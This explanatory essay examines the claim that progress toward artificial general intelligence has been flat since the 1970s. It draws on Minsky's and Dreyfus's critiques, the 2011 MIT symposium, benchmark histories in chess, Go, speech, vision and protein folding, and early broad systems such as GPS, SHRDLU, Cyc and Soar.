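# Has progress toward artificial general intelligence been flat since the 1970s?

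## What is claimed, and which researchers have claimed it?

Some researchers hold that artificial intelligence (AI) has made no progress toward its original aim since the 1970s, and a number of technology investors have said much the same. AI became a research field in the 1950s, when its founders set out to make machines that think, learn and solve problems as people do. Most of the programs the field has produced do one thing, such as playing chess or turning speech into text, and many do it very well. Researchers have long disagreed about whether such programs bring the original aim any closer.

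The best-known statement of this view comes from Marvin Minsky, who started the AI group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with John McCarthy. In a speech at Boston University, which Wired News reported in May 2003, Minsky said that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". According to The Kurzweil Library's *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (2003), he accused researchers of giving up on building a fully autonomous, thinking machine. He also complained that graduate students were wasting three years of their lives soldering and repairing "stupid little robots" instead of making them smart.

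The neglected problem he had in mind was commonsense reasoning, judging by the account of his remarks in Jim Davies's *AI is not brain dead, but perhaps it's mentally handicapped* (2005). Davies, an AI researcher, named one major project then working on it, Cyc, whose staff were writing everyday knowledge into a database by hand. Common sense here means what people know without ever having been told. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory for most of its existence, gave an example at a 2011 panel (transcribed in InfiniteMIT's *Brains, Minds and Machines*). A listener who hears that Sebastian kissed Erin knows at once that Sebastian touched her. The listener seems to get this from imagining the scene rather than from reasoning.

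Minsky had been complaining for years. In a 1993 conversation that appears in Scientific American's *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)*, he accused researchers of "defining smaller and smaller subspecialties" and blamed "physics envy", the wish to reduce the brain to simple formulae. He was mostly alleging that people had stopped trying to solve the larger problem. From outside, that looks the same as trying for thirty years and failing, but only failure after real effort is much evidence that the problem is hard.

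He was also measuring against a very high standard, which he had partly set himself. In 1967 he predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence tragedies* (2008) quotes this prediction and describes AI as a failure by its pioneers' standards. It says the field has had much more success with "domain-specific" intelligences, and gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

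### Narrow AI and artificial general intelligence

Deep Blue is a standard case of narrow AI, a system built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) describe narrow AI as solving one type of problem at a time. They observe that a programmer or data scientist studies the problem, works out how to solve it and writes the solution into the program. Much of the intelligence is then the programmer's, and somebody has to repeat this work for the next problem.

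Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the cognitive tasks a person can, though definitions differ in emphasis. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term, in 1997. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that people could use in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. In their 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin put more weight on learning. They described systems that would have some understanding of themselves and be able "to learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when their makers created them.

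Accounts of how the book got its title disagree slightly. Burnell and colleagues say Shane Legg came up with it in 2001, while Voss and Jovanović say Goertzel, Legg and Voss did so together in 2002. Legg is an author of the first paper and Voss of the second, so neither account is neutral. Voss and Jovanović write that by 2001 several researchers had independently concluded that it was time to return to the field's original aim, and they wanted a new term because "AI" had come to mean the narrow kind. Minsky was therefore not alone in 2003 in thinking that most of the field had turned to other things.

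### Three readings of "no progress"

The claim that AI has made no progress toward general intelligence can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

On the capability reading, the claim is that no system has become more general. The machines of 2003 were better than those of 1975, but each only in its own area. A single system that did well over a wider range of tasks than any earlier system, without being rebuilt for each one, would refute this. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose roughly this kind of test. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, evaluators would give a varied set of private tasks to both the system and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people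 the system outperforms in each faculty. A general advance would raise the percentages for nearly all the faculties, while a narrow one would raise only one.

On the method reading, machines may have improved, but nobody has found an important new idea about general intelligence. Refuting this requires an idea that nobody had in the 1970s, plus evidence that systems with the idea are more general than similar systems without it. That is harder to establish than a score, because people can argue for a long time over what is new and what is important. For example, Mitchell (2021) writes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that deep neural networks, which are layered systems loosely modelled on the brain, had been around since the 1970s. She attributes their success from about 2010 to huge datasets from the Web, fast parallel chips and innovations in training methods. Readers can disagree about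 whether those training innovations are important enough to refute the method reading or whether the networks are an old idea running on new hardware.

On the distance reading, the remaining distance to human-level AI has not shrunk noticeably, even if systems have become somewhat more general and some of the ideas are new. Refuting this requires an agreed definition of human-level AI and measurements showing a noticeably smaller gap at a later date. A marked fall in the number of human tasks that no single system can do would count, as would improvement in the faculties where systems do worst. This reading is the hardest to refute, because a defender can always reply that the hard part lies in whatever nobody has measured yet. It is also difficult to support, because anyone who says the gap has not closed needs some idea of how wide it was.

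If a laboratory ran a method from the 1970s on a vastly larger computer and got a machine that was competent at hundreds of jobs, the capability reading would be false, but the method reading could still be true. A correct new theory of how people form concepts would refute only the method reading if nobody had yet turned it into a working program. Dates matter as well. A system that became much more general in 2020 would refute the claim that progress has been flat from the 1970s to today, but it would have no bearing on whether Minsky was right when he spoke.

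### Ten tasks, ten programs and one system

A small example with numbers shows how both sides in this dispute can be looking at real evidence. Take ten tasks, each scored from 0 to 100. To get the best-per-task score, find the best result that any system has reached on each task and average those ten results. To get the best-single-system score, average each system's results over all ten tasks and keep the highest of the averages. If $x_{s,t}$ is the result of system $s$ on task $t$, and there are $n$ tasks, then

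$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\max_{s}x_{s,t}\qquad\text{and}\qquad S=\max_{s}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}x_{s,t}$$

where $B$ is the best-per-task score and $S$ the best-single-system score. $S$ can never exceed $B$, because no system does better on a task than the best result on that task.

At the start there are ten programs. Each scores 20 on its own task and 0 on the other nine, so $B$ is 20 and $S$ is 2. After years of work, every program scores 90 on its own task but still scores 0 on the rest. Then somebody builds one system that scores 70 on all ten tasks.

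| State of the field | Best-per-task score | Best-single-system score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten programs, each at 20 on its own task | 20 | 2 |
| Ten programs, each at 90 on its own task | 90 | 9 |
| The same ten programs, plus one system at 70 on every task | 90 | 70 |

The records on individual tasks improve enormously in the first period and not at all in the second, because the new system loses to a specialist on every task. The best single machine for all ten jobs barely improves in the first period, then jumps from 9 to 70 in the second. So narrow abilities can improve while general ability stagnates, and a general advance can happen without breaking any task record.

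The rise from 2 to 9 is a little misleading. No program became able to do a second task in that period; the average rose only because a specialist's own task makes up a tenth of it. Dividing $S$ by $B$ shows this. The ratio is 0.1 both at the start and after all the specialists have improved, then about 0.78 once the broad system arrives. With pure specialists, it stays at $1/n$ however good they get.

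The best-single-system score can also be gamed. An engineer could put the ten specialist programs in one box, with a switch that sends each problem to the right program. The box would score 90 on every task and beat the broad system without teaching researchers anything about general intelligence. On an eleventh task that the engineer did not foresee, the box would score 0, while a system that can learn may do better. Goertzel and Pennachin's definition excludes the box because a system must handle new problems to qualify, and the private test tasks that Burnell and colleagues call for would expose it. Real tasks also have no agreed list or equal weights, so the result depends partly on who chooses the tasks.

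### How contemporaries answered Minsky

Techdirt's *Minsky Blasts Modern AI Research* (2003) reports that the researchers Minsky criticized said they felt a bit insulted, though nobody seemed very surprised. The site advised him to get to work on the field himself if he disliked the state it was in.

Davies gave a more considered answer, which accepted part of the criticism. He agreed that his colleagues neglected "the Great Work", the project of reproducing human-level intelligence in a machine, and that many of them couldn't explain how their findings fitted into it. He also explained why a sensible person might avoid it. In his view, the Great Work is hard to fund and yields few testable hypotheses. It probably requires combining systems that other people built, which leads others to ask what one's own contribution was. So people instead adapt A*, a standard search algorithm, to a particular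 domain.

He objected to the word "brain-dead", pointing out that researchers had spent years getting speech recognition to the point where a credit card company's computer could understand a caller on the phone. That is a fair answer to the claim that nothing of interest had happened, which is roughly how Techdirt paraphrased the speech. It is a weak answer to the capability reading, because a telephone system that recognises speech is one of the ten programs going from 20 to 90.

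Davies's other objection is stronger. He argued that Minsky was looking at high-level reasoning and overlooking perception and movement, where the field had made some progress on problems that had turned out to be very difficult. A general machine would presumably need to see and hear, so work on perception might count toward the general aim in a way that a better chess program does not. Minsky could not easily dismiss this, because, as Mitchell recalls, he had himself explained the field's troubles by saying that "easy things are hard", meaning that what people do without thinking, such as making sense of what they see, is hardest for machines.

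Mind Hacks' *Minsky slams modern AI* (2005) offers a third reply, that critics of AI keep changing their test for intelligence. In the 1960s people said that computers would never beat humans at chess, because chess requires intelligence. When computers began to win regularly in the 1980s, the critics changed their view of chess. The complaint is partly right, but the critics also had a reason to change their minds. If a machine that can do nothing else plays excellent chess, then chess does not require general intelligence and was a bad test of it. The complaint is strong only against someone who refuses to name a test in advance.

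### The MIT symposium of 2011

In 2011, eight years after the Boston speech, MIT held a symposium on brains, minds and machines for its 150th anniversary. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence* described its subject as "Whatever happened to AI?" Tomaso Poggio, a neuroscientist and one of the organisers, opened it by listing recent successes: Deep Blue, Google search, the Jeopardy-playing program Watson, and Mobileye's vision system for cars. According to the InfiniteMIT transcript, he credited each with human-level performance "in a narrow domain" but called none of them intelligent, and said the problem of making an intelligent machine was "still wide open". His co-organiser Josh Tenenbaum made the same point the next day. He said that with a well-defined task and enough resources, one can build a system that reaches even expert level at it. MIT News' *Of minds and machines* also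 reports his observation that no robot could learn languages, play chess, dance, negotiate a job offer and get along with people. This claim is almost purely about capability, the capability reading, and was easy to check at the time by looking at existing machines.

Minsky himself said less about the state of the field than people tend to assume. He spent most of his ten minutes reminiscing, and his one direct judgment was about robots. Two months earlier, an earthquake and tsunami had wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and he asked why nobody had a robot to send in and repair the reactors. He answered that robotics had made a lot of progress in the 1960s and 1970s, and "then something went wrong". He said students now slaved over robots that danced or played soccer, without making them any smarter.

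Minsky told the audience that he had once invited the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov to see his old robots, but Asimov declined because he was imagining really intelligent robots and felt sure that Minsky's were stupid. "Which they were", Minsky added; they could play a very slow game of ping-pong. He missed the ambition and patience of earlier research. When he and McCarthy took summer jobs at Bell Laboratories in the early 1950s, someone told them not to work on any problem that would take less than thirty years. By 2011, a young academic had six or seven years to earn tenure and could hardly get a five-year grant.

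Winston spoke last. He regretted that Minsky had run out of time before he could assess the past twenty years of AI, and offered to simulate the missing assessment. He then said nothing, and announced that the simulation was over. This joke, which is sometimes all that people remember of the evening, is Winston's version of Minsky's opinion.

Winston's own opinion was much milder than the charge of brain death. He said that many people would dispute that there had been no progress, but he did not think anyone would dispute that there could have been more. He traced the trouble to the 1980s, when AI turned out to be useful and commerce distracted the field. The end of the Cold War changed what sponsors wanted, from science to short-term demonstrations. Worst of all, in his view, researchers regrouped around techniques, with separate conferences and job advertisements for neural networks, genetic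 algorithms and probabilistic inference. A community that forms around a technique tends to choose problems that the technique can handle. Winston nevertheless thought that people were slowly becoming "less stupid" about what to do. Hardly any evidence could contradict his claim that there could have been more progress, since a field can advance a great deal and still fall short of what it could have done.

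The linguist Noam Chomsky argued for a version of the method reading in the discussion afterwards. He said that statistical programs for language succeed only in the odd sense of "approximating unanalyzed data". By his analogy, someone who videotaped enough swarming bees could predict the next swarm better than a bee scientist can, but would still understand nothing about bees. This is a serious point about science, but it has less bearing on what machines can do, because a program that predicts well across many subjects might be quite general without providing the understanding Chomsky wants.

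Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who founded iRobot, spoke the day after Minsky. He said that millions of his company's Roombas were vacuuming floors and that its machines were measuring radiation at Fukushima. MIT News does not present this as an answer to Minsky, and measuring radiation is much easier than repairing a reactor, but robots had gone into the plant. Brooks also took a set of keys from his pocket and said he was not at all confident he could design a robot to do the same. He said an aeroplane that flew itself from Boston to Los Angeles would be far easier to design.

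The setting is a reason to discount these pessimistic claims slightly. The symposium was in part "a launch party", as MIT News put it, for a new MIT research programme on intelligence. Speakers who said that the great problem was unsolved and that it was time to try again were also making the case for the programme.

The physicist David Deutsch made a more sweeping claim in a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, writing that the quest for AGI had made no progress at all in its six decades. He did not doubt that AGI was possible, since he took the laws of physics to imply that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including a working brain. He argued that the field lacked the necessary philosophy, because nobody could say how a mind creates new explanations. Until somebody could, he thought, improving existing programs would not help. This is the strongest form of the method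 reading. It assumes that people must understand how minds create explanations before they can build a machine that does so, which is open to doubt because natural selection produced such minds without a theory.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) made the oldest of these arguments in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation. He found "signs of stagnation" in AI when the field was barely ten years old. In game playing, problem solving and translation, he saw early, dramatic success followed by sudden difficulty. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960, the chess program he had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Five government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine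 translation. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel reviewed that work and observed that researchers had quickly solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and that the few remaining were very hard.

Bar-Hillel also named this mistake the "first-step fallacy". Dreyfus later described it, in a passage Mitchell quotes, as the belief that researchers have been "inching along" a single path toward AI since their very first programs, so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Mitchell finds the same belief in the publicity for Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, each of which someone hailed as a step toward general AI. Following Dreyfus, she adds that researchers who assume such a continuum keep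 running into the problem of common sense.

The argument is logically sound but limited. It shows that one cannot infer progress toward general intelligence from progress on a narrow task, but not that narrow progress never leads there. A bystander who watched the Wright brothers fly gliders in 1902 and called the gliders a first step toward powered flight would have reasoned just as the AI optimists did. He would have been right, because the brothers used the means of control they had worked out on the gliders in their powered machine a year later. Early on, an observer may not be able to tell this kind of progress from a monkey's progress up a tree.

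The cases differ in whether what made the early success possible also helps with the next task. That depends on the particular system, so it can't be determined from the analogy. Voss and Jovanović's observation about borrowed intelligence suggests one way to examine it. If a chess program is good because programmers studied chess, not much will carry over to translation, but a lot might if the program is good because it contains a procedure that can learn many things.

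The monkey also blurs the readings distinguished above, because climbing a tree does bring it closer to the moon. With the moon overhead, a twenty-metre tree covers about one part in twenty million of the distance. Stuart Dreyfus's joke therefore fits the distance reading, in which the climb is real but does not matter. A critic who accepts that some new system is far more general than its predecessors can still say that it is only a taller tree. To support that claim, the critic needs a reason to think that no tree reaches the goal, and the fallacy does not provide one.

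Dreyfus argued in 1965 that people rely on forms of information processing that digital computer programs leave out. He said people are marginally aware of things outside their focus of attention, can tell what is essential from what is accidental, and tolerate ambiguity without listing every possible meaning. He concluded that significant developments in areas that depend on these abilities would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer. This is a prediction about digital computers, so later machines can provide evidence for or against it.

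Two decades later, McCarthy (1986) rejected the Dreyfus brothers' conclusion but, in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, called their account of the field approximately correct as far as it went. He objected that their list of ideas left out his own research programme on programs with common sense. He wrote that he had always thought AI likely to be a difficult scientific problem because this programme had seemed difficult when he proposed it in 1958. On that view, decades of slow progress are about what one should expect, and they do not show whether the approach is wrong or just needs more time.

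Chess, the case Dreyfus documented most fully, gives some support to both sides. He was right that Simon's prediction of a computer world champion within ten years was unrealistic, since it took forty. But the stagnation he described in 1965, when no program could play even good amateur chess, did end. A machine eventually beat the world champion, although that machine could not have followed a conversation about the match.

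## How fast have narrow systems improved since the 1970s?

Narrow systems have improved a great deal since the 1970s on most tasks that have been tracked for a long time, though at uneven rates. Chess and Go programs improved fairly steadily for decades, while programs that recognise objects or predict the shapes of proteins improved slowly for years and then sharply. A different program usually holds the record on each task, so these are gains in the best score on each task.

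### Chess

Chess organisers measure strength in Elo points, which they work out from the results of games. If one player's rating is $d$ points above another's, the stronger player should score on average

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 50 points gives 0.57, and a lead of 200 gives 0.76.

Machines have played chess at some human level since at least 1957, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) puts the best programs of 1980 at about 2,000 points, roughly the level of a strong club player. In 1984 the Swedish Chess Computer Association began playing programs against one another and publishing their ratings. Its list starts below 2,000 because it covered small computers, while the strongest programs of 1980 ran on mainframes or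 special machines.

| End of year | Top rating on the Swedish list | Hardware of the top program |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1,631 | 4 MHz chess computer |
| 1990 | 2,138 | 36 MHz chess computer |
| 2000 | 2,607 | 450 MHz PC |
| 2007 | 2,935 | 1,200 MHz PC |
| 2008 | 3,238 | four-core 2,400 MHz PC |
| 2013 | 3,241 | four-core 2,400 MHz PC |
| 2020 | 3,573 | eight-core 3,600 MHz PC |
| 2023 | 3,586 | PC with a graphics card |

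Between 1984 and 2020, the top rating among chess programs rose by an average of 54 points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found one notable break in this trend, in 2008, when the rating jumped by about four years' worth of progress at the usual rate. Part of that jump came from the testers' move to faster computers that year. Grace reports that the average program gained 120 points at the time, and a new program, Rybka 3, probably accounts for most of the rest. The top rating then hardly changed for five years.

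Several well-known charts of computer chess draw on this one list, including Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) and Eckersley and Nasser's collection in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*. Their agreement doesn't independently confirm the overall rise, though few people doubt it.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but a better player can lose a short match. According to AI Impacts, the top machine rating passed the top human rating in 2006. Chess programs have kept improving since then. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish, a free chess engine, estimated that it could match the human champion with a thousandth of his thinking time.

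Progress has recently become harder to see on this scale. On the unofficial ratings of the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish gained 470 points in its fastest games between February 2018 and January 2026, but only 268 in its slowest. Engines with plenty of time may be approaching a ceiling, because they now draw most of their games against one another and a better engine has few chances to win. Stockfish 19, from September 2026, still gained up to 44 points over its predecessor.

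### Go

Go players measure a difference in strength by the handicap, the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. According to Grace, programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Progress was uneven from year to year. Until 2000, a competition called the Ing Cup offered prizes to programs that could beat strong teenage players with a given handicap. The winning handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but during another period it did not fall for three years.

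In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. It was much stronger than earlier programs, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better algorithms. The largest version in DeepMind's published account used 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary processors, more computing power than any previous Go program. Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* argues that on equal hardware, AlphaGo's advantage over earlier programs was probably real but much smaller.

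### Speech, images and proteins

In 1976 Harpy, a speech recogniser at Carnegie Mellon University, could handle a vocabulary of 1,011 words. By the mid-1990s researchers were testing systems on Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. The systems' word error rate (the number of words they got wrong, omitted or inserted, divided by the number spoken) was more than 40%.

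Progress later seemed to stall. Grace cites the speech researcher Roger Moore, who claimed in 2012 that error rates for conversational speech were levelling off at 20–50%. He was wrong about Switchboard, where Microsoft researchers had already cut errors by about a third in 2011 using a deep neural network. In 2017, both Microsoft and IBM reported Switchboard error rates of about 5%, close to those of professional transcribers. However, Switchboard callers talk about set topics on fairly clear lines, so machines could not necessarily follow a noisy dinner party as well.

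Image classification improved more suddenly. In the ImageNet competition, a system must identify the main object in a photograph from 1,000 categories. It makes an error if the right category is not among its five best guesses. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team got about 15% of the images wrong, while the other teams got about 25% wrong. By 2015 the best error rate was below 4%.

In an email that Grace quotes, Yann LeCun, who had developed this kind of network decades earlier, described the 2012 method as "my good old convolutional net" with a few tricks. He credited the result to a very efficient program for graphics processors, a large dataset and eight months of trying things out. This supports Mitchell's account of neural networks as an old idea that needed data and fast chips, and shows that results can improve suddenly without a sudden new idea.

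Protein structure prediction shows the clearest jump of the five examples. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested predictions of those shapes every two years, using structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the chain that the prediction puts close to its real position. For the hardest proteins, those with no known relative whose structure could be copied, the best median score was around 40 in 2016 and had risen little in a decade. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020.

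Progress on some narrow tasks has been much less impressive. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whom Grace consulted, pointed to programs that extract facts from news stories. A 1979 program by a single graduate student got about 40% of the facts right on a few subjects, and some thirty-five years later the best systems got about 65%. Davis warned that the figures come from different tests and are not comparable. Still, progress does not look rapid, despite at least twenty years of intensive work in the area. Anyone who looks only at chess and vision will overestimate how fast narrow AI improved in general.

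Whether progress appears to slow also depends on the measure. When a speech recogniser's error rate falls from 40% to 20%, its accuracy rises by twenty percentage points, while a fall from 10% to 5% adds only five. Both changes halve the number of mistakes, and the second may matter more to someone correcting the transcript.

### Better algorithms and faster hardware

Some of these gains came from better algorithms, the procedures that programs follow, and some came from faster machines. Grace tried to separate the two in six areas of computing, not all of them AI. Some of her tests ran competing programs on identical hardware, so any gain had to come from software. In other cases, she subtracted the estimated contribution of faster hardware from the overall improvement.

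| Area | Typical yearly gain up to 2013 | Contribution of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Logical satisfiability (finding values that make a set of conditions true) | 5–15% better performance | Little, since competition hardware barely changed |
| Chess and Go | About 50 Elo points in chess, one stone in Go | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by 5.5 digits | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | Varied by application | About half |
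| Mixed integer programming (planning problems with some whole-number quantities) | Speed roughly doubled | None, on fixed hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

Grace estimates that, overall, algorithms contributed 50–100% as much as hardware. This means that between a third and a half of the combined improvement from hardware and algorithms came from algorithms.

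Chess offers a rough check on that figure. According to programmers' folklore, doubling the processor's speed adds about 60 Elo points, which Grace found close to her other estimates. If speed doubles every two years, hardware alone adds 30 points a year, somewhat more than half of the 50 that programs gained each year. This calculation is crude because extra speed helps less as programs get stronger, and Grace calls the chess estimates very noisy.

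The contributions of hardware and software are hard to separate, even in principle. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, notes that faster machines let researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms, while better software lets a program use many processors at once. Hinton's winning network needed both an old algorithm and a new kind of chip, and dividing the credit between them would be arbitrary.

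Grace's sample probably also overstates the field's progress. Integer programming came to her attention because it had improved so much, and the physics examples came from a report written to argue for more simulation research. She adds that people often improve what they can easily measure faster than what they want. For example, it is easier to test how well speech recognition works in one setting than how many settings it works in. Records like these are therefore especially weak evidence about generality.

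Later studies confirm that algorithms matter but find that their rates of improvement vary widely. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Thompson and Sherry (2022) used 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to trace families of algorithms for particular problems. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, but for very large problems, 43% had improved at least as fast as hardware. The study mostly covers classical computer science, such as sorting and searching, so it provides little evidence about AI specifically.

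OpenAI measured how much computation it took to train an image-classification network to a fixed level of performance. Between 2012 and 2019, the amount needed to match Hinton's winning network fell 44-fold, halving about every sixteen months. Chips following the usual two-year doubling would have brought an 11-fold gain over the same period. So in vision, after Grace's study, algorithms improved faster than chips, though developers also spent far more on computation. AI Impacts had warned by 2017 that her figures stopped in 2013 and that machine learning had since sped up.

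### How Deep Blue played chess

Claude Shannon, who in 1949 wrote one of the first papers on computer chess, hoped the game would "act as a wedge in attacking other problems". AI Impacts quotes this as an example of the belief that chess was related to intelligence in general. The design of Deep Blue, the most famous product of that research, shows why Shannon's hope mostly failed.

The machine chose its moves by search. It listed the legal moves in a position, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on, many moves deep. It scored every final position and worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its best move. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about $35^6$, or 1.8 billion, positions to consider six half-moves ahead (three by each player).

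A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work. Suppose the machine has found a move that keeps the game level and is now examining another. If it finds one reply that wins its queen for nothing, it can reject the second move without examining the other replies. In the best case, pruning reduces 1.8 billion positions to about 86,000. More generally, each extra half-move multiplies the computation by about six, which is near the square root of 35, instead of by 35. That agrees with an estimate by David Levy and Monty Newborn, reported by Grace, that a sixfold increase in speed lets a program look one level deeper.

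The scores came from an evaluation function, which can be written roughly as

$$V(p)=\sum_i w_i f_i(p)$$

where each $f_i$ describes a feature of position $p$, such as an exposed king or a pawn with a clear path to promotion, and the weight $w_i$ reflects its importance. Deep Blue had about 8,000 such features. Its designers set out to include everything they could find in chess books, then added features to deal with known weaknesses of computer players. They tuned many of the weights by hand with advice from grandmasters, and used a database of grandmaster games to guide play in the opening.

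Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, describes Deep Blue's hardware, which combined a 30-node IBM supercomputer with 480 custom chips that could each generate chess moves and evaluate positions. The system examined about 200 million positions a second. One of Hsu's original aims was to see what would happen if he made an earlier chess machine a thousand times faster.

Some of this work could be useful elsewhere. Alpha-beta search can play draughts or Othello if somebody supplies the rules and a new evaluation function, and the methods for dividing a search among many processors carry over too. The designers also suggested that their way of using expert decisions to guide a search might help with medical diagnosis or stock trading. But the 8,000 features had no meaning outside chess, and the chips could not even play draughts. Most of the new work was therefore specific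 to chess, and most of what could be reused was old, including alpha-beta search, which had existed for about forty years by 1997.

For this reason, Hernández-Orallo (2016) suggests in *AI Evaluation* that it was really the research team, with the help of a powerful computer, that defeated Kasparov. Brundage applies the same idea to measuring progress, counting a system as a bigger advance if it needed less human tuning to reach a given level of performance. By that rule, Deep Blue was a smaller advance in AI than in chess.

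Later chess programs did better on this count. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that had learned to evaluate positions from examples, and Stockfish's rating in fast games rose by 168 points within eight months. The design came from programmers of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Their knowledge of shogi would not have helped a chess program, but a procedure that learns from shogi positions can also learn from chess positions. AlphaZero went further and learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. These are all board games with fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike most work.

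### The AI effect

Mind Hacks accused critics of changing their test. Researchers call this the "AI effect", in which people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Schank described the problem in 1983 in *The Current State Of AI*. If AI means getting machines to do what only people have done, then each success stops being AI as soon as a computer achieves it, and the field can never have any successes to show.

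If all ten programs in the ten-task example first score 20 on their own tasks, and two of them then improve to 90, the best-per-task score rises from 20 to 34. If people then drop the two solved tasks because they decide those tasks never needed intelligence, the score over the remaining eight is 20 again. The AI effect can therefore make steady progress on narrow tasks look like no progress. But it doesn't change chess ratings or word error rates, which is a good reason to prefer dated records to people's impressions of the field.

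Removing solved tasks from the list does much less to explain the lack of general systems, because putting the two solved tasks back barely changes the best single system's score. All the records above are consistent with the capability reading.

Some of the reclassification is also justified, as chess showed. Hernández-Orallo quotes Minsky's definition of AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Deep Blue easily meets that definition. But Hernández-Orallo points out that machines often do such things without being intelligent, and that they succeed partly because of this, since a system built for one purpose can be more predictable than a person.

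Critics also sometimes changed the test before a program had passed it. In the same 1983 article, Schank wrote that an AI program that does not learn "is no AI program", and admitted that this would disqualify the work of most people in the field, including nearly all the programs from his own laboratory at Yale. He complained that a story-understanding program could read the same story three times without getting bored or even noticing. Deep Blue would have failed his test in 1997, because its programmers learned from its defeats but the machine did not. The learning systems that won at image recognition and Go have a better claim to pass, at least during training. However, Schank also wanted one basic theory to cover everything from forecasting the weather to coaching a football team.

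## Was general AI flat from the 1970s to about 2010, and if so, why?

General AI was close to flat between the 1970s and about 2010, judging by what its broadest systems could do. But in those decades researchers developed most of the learning methods that later systems depend on. A few projects aimed at breadth, and these are a better test of generality than records on single tasks.

### The General Problem Solver and SHRDLU

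Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. Its user described a starting situation, a goal and the available operations, and supplied a table showing which operations reduce which kinds of difference. GPS compared the situation with the goal, chose the most important difference and searched for an operation to reduce it. If that operation was not yet possible, GPS first tried to make it possible. A traveller reasons this way when she decides to fly to another city, realises she must first get to the airport, and looks for a bus.

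A 1969 book by George Ernst and Newell lists eleven kinds of problem that GPS could handle, including logic proofs, simple integrals and the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. GPS was therefore broader than most later programs. But the problems were tiny, and a person had to translate each one into the program's notation and work out the table of differences, which was often the hard part. American Heritage (2001) reports that Newell and Simon abandoned GPS in 1967 as too ambitious.

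Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970. The program held a typed conversation about toy blocks on a simulated table and moved a simulated arm to carry out commands. It could answer questions, accept new facts and use earlier sentences to interpret later ones. Winograd (1974) explained in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that programs of that generation handled more of the language than earlier ones because they talked about a very narrow part of the world.

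One of his examples shows why it was hard to widen that part. If a fish was "bought by the cook", the cook is the buyer, but if it was "bought by the river", the river is where the sale happened. The grammar looks the same, so a reader can tell the difference only by knowing that rivers don't buy things. A programmer can write down nearly every fact of this kind about a table of blocks, but not about ordinary life.

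### Cyc, Soar, game players, chatbots and Watson

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write down those facts anyway. In 1986 he estimated the job would take about 350 person-years. By 2017 it had taken more than 1,000, and the database held about 24 million rules and assertions. One entry, described in American Heritage, defines an animal's mother as its female biological parent. The magazine objected that such a database reflects nothing about how people acquire knowledge, and that people do not store a skill like walking as sentences. Cyc could draw conclusions on many subjects, but only where its staff had entered enough facts. Lenat had hoped it would contain enough knowledge by the mid-1990s to learn mostly by reading, but it didn't get that far.

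Soar, which John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Newell began in the early 1980s, was more like GPS. Its knowledge consists of if-then rules. When the rules do not settle what to do next, Soar treats the deadlock as a new problem, solves it by search and stores the solution as another rule for reuse. Researchers used Soar to solve puzzles, configure computers and control robots. In a 1997 American military exercise, Soar programs flew hundreds of simulated aircraft missions. Although the framework was general, each program that people built in it was narrow. The programs in the exercise needed more than 5,000 rules, nearly all written by people, and rules about air combat are no help in configuring a computer.

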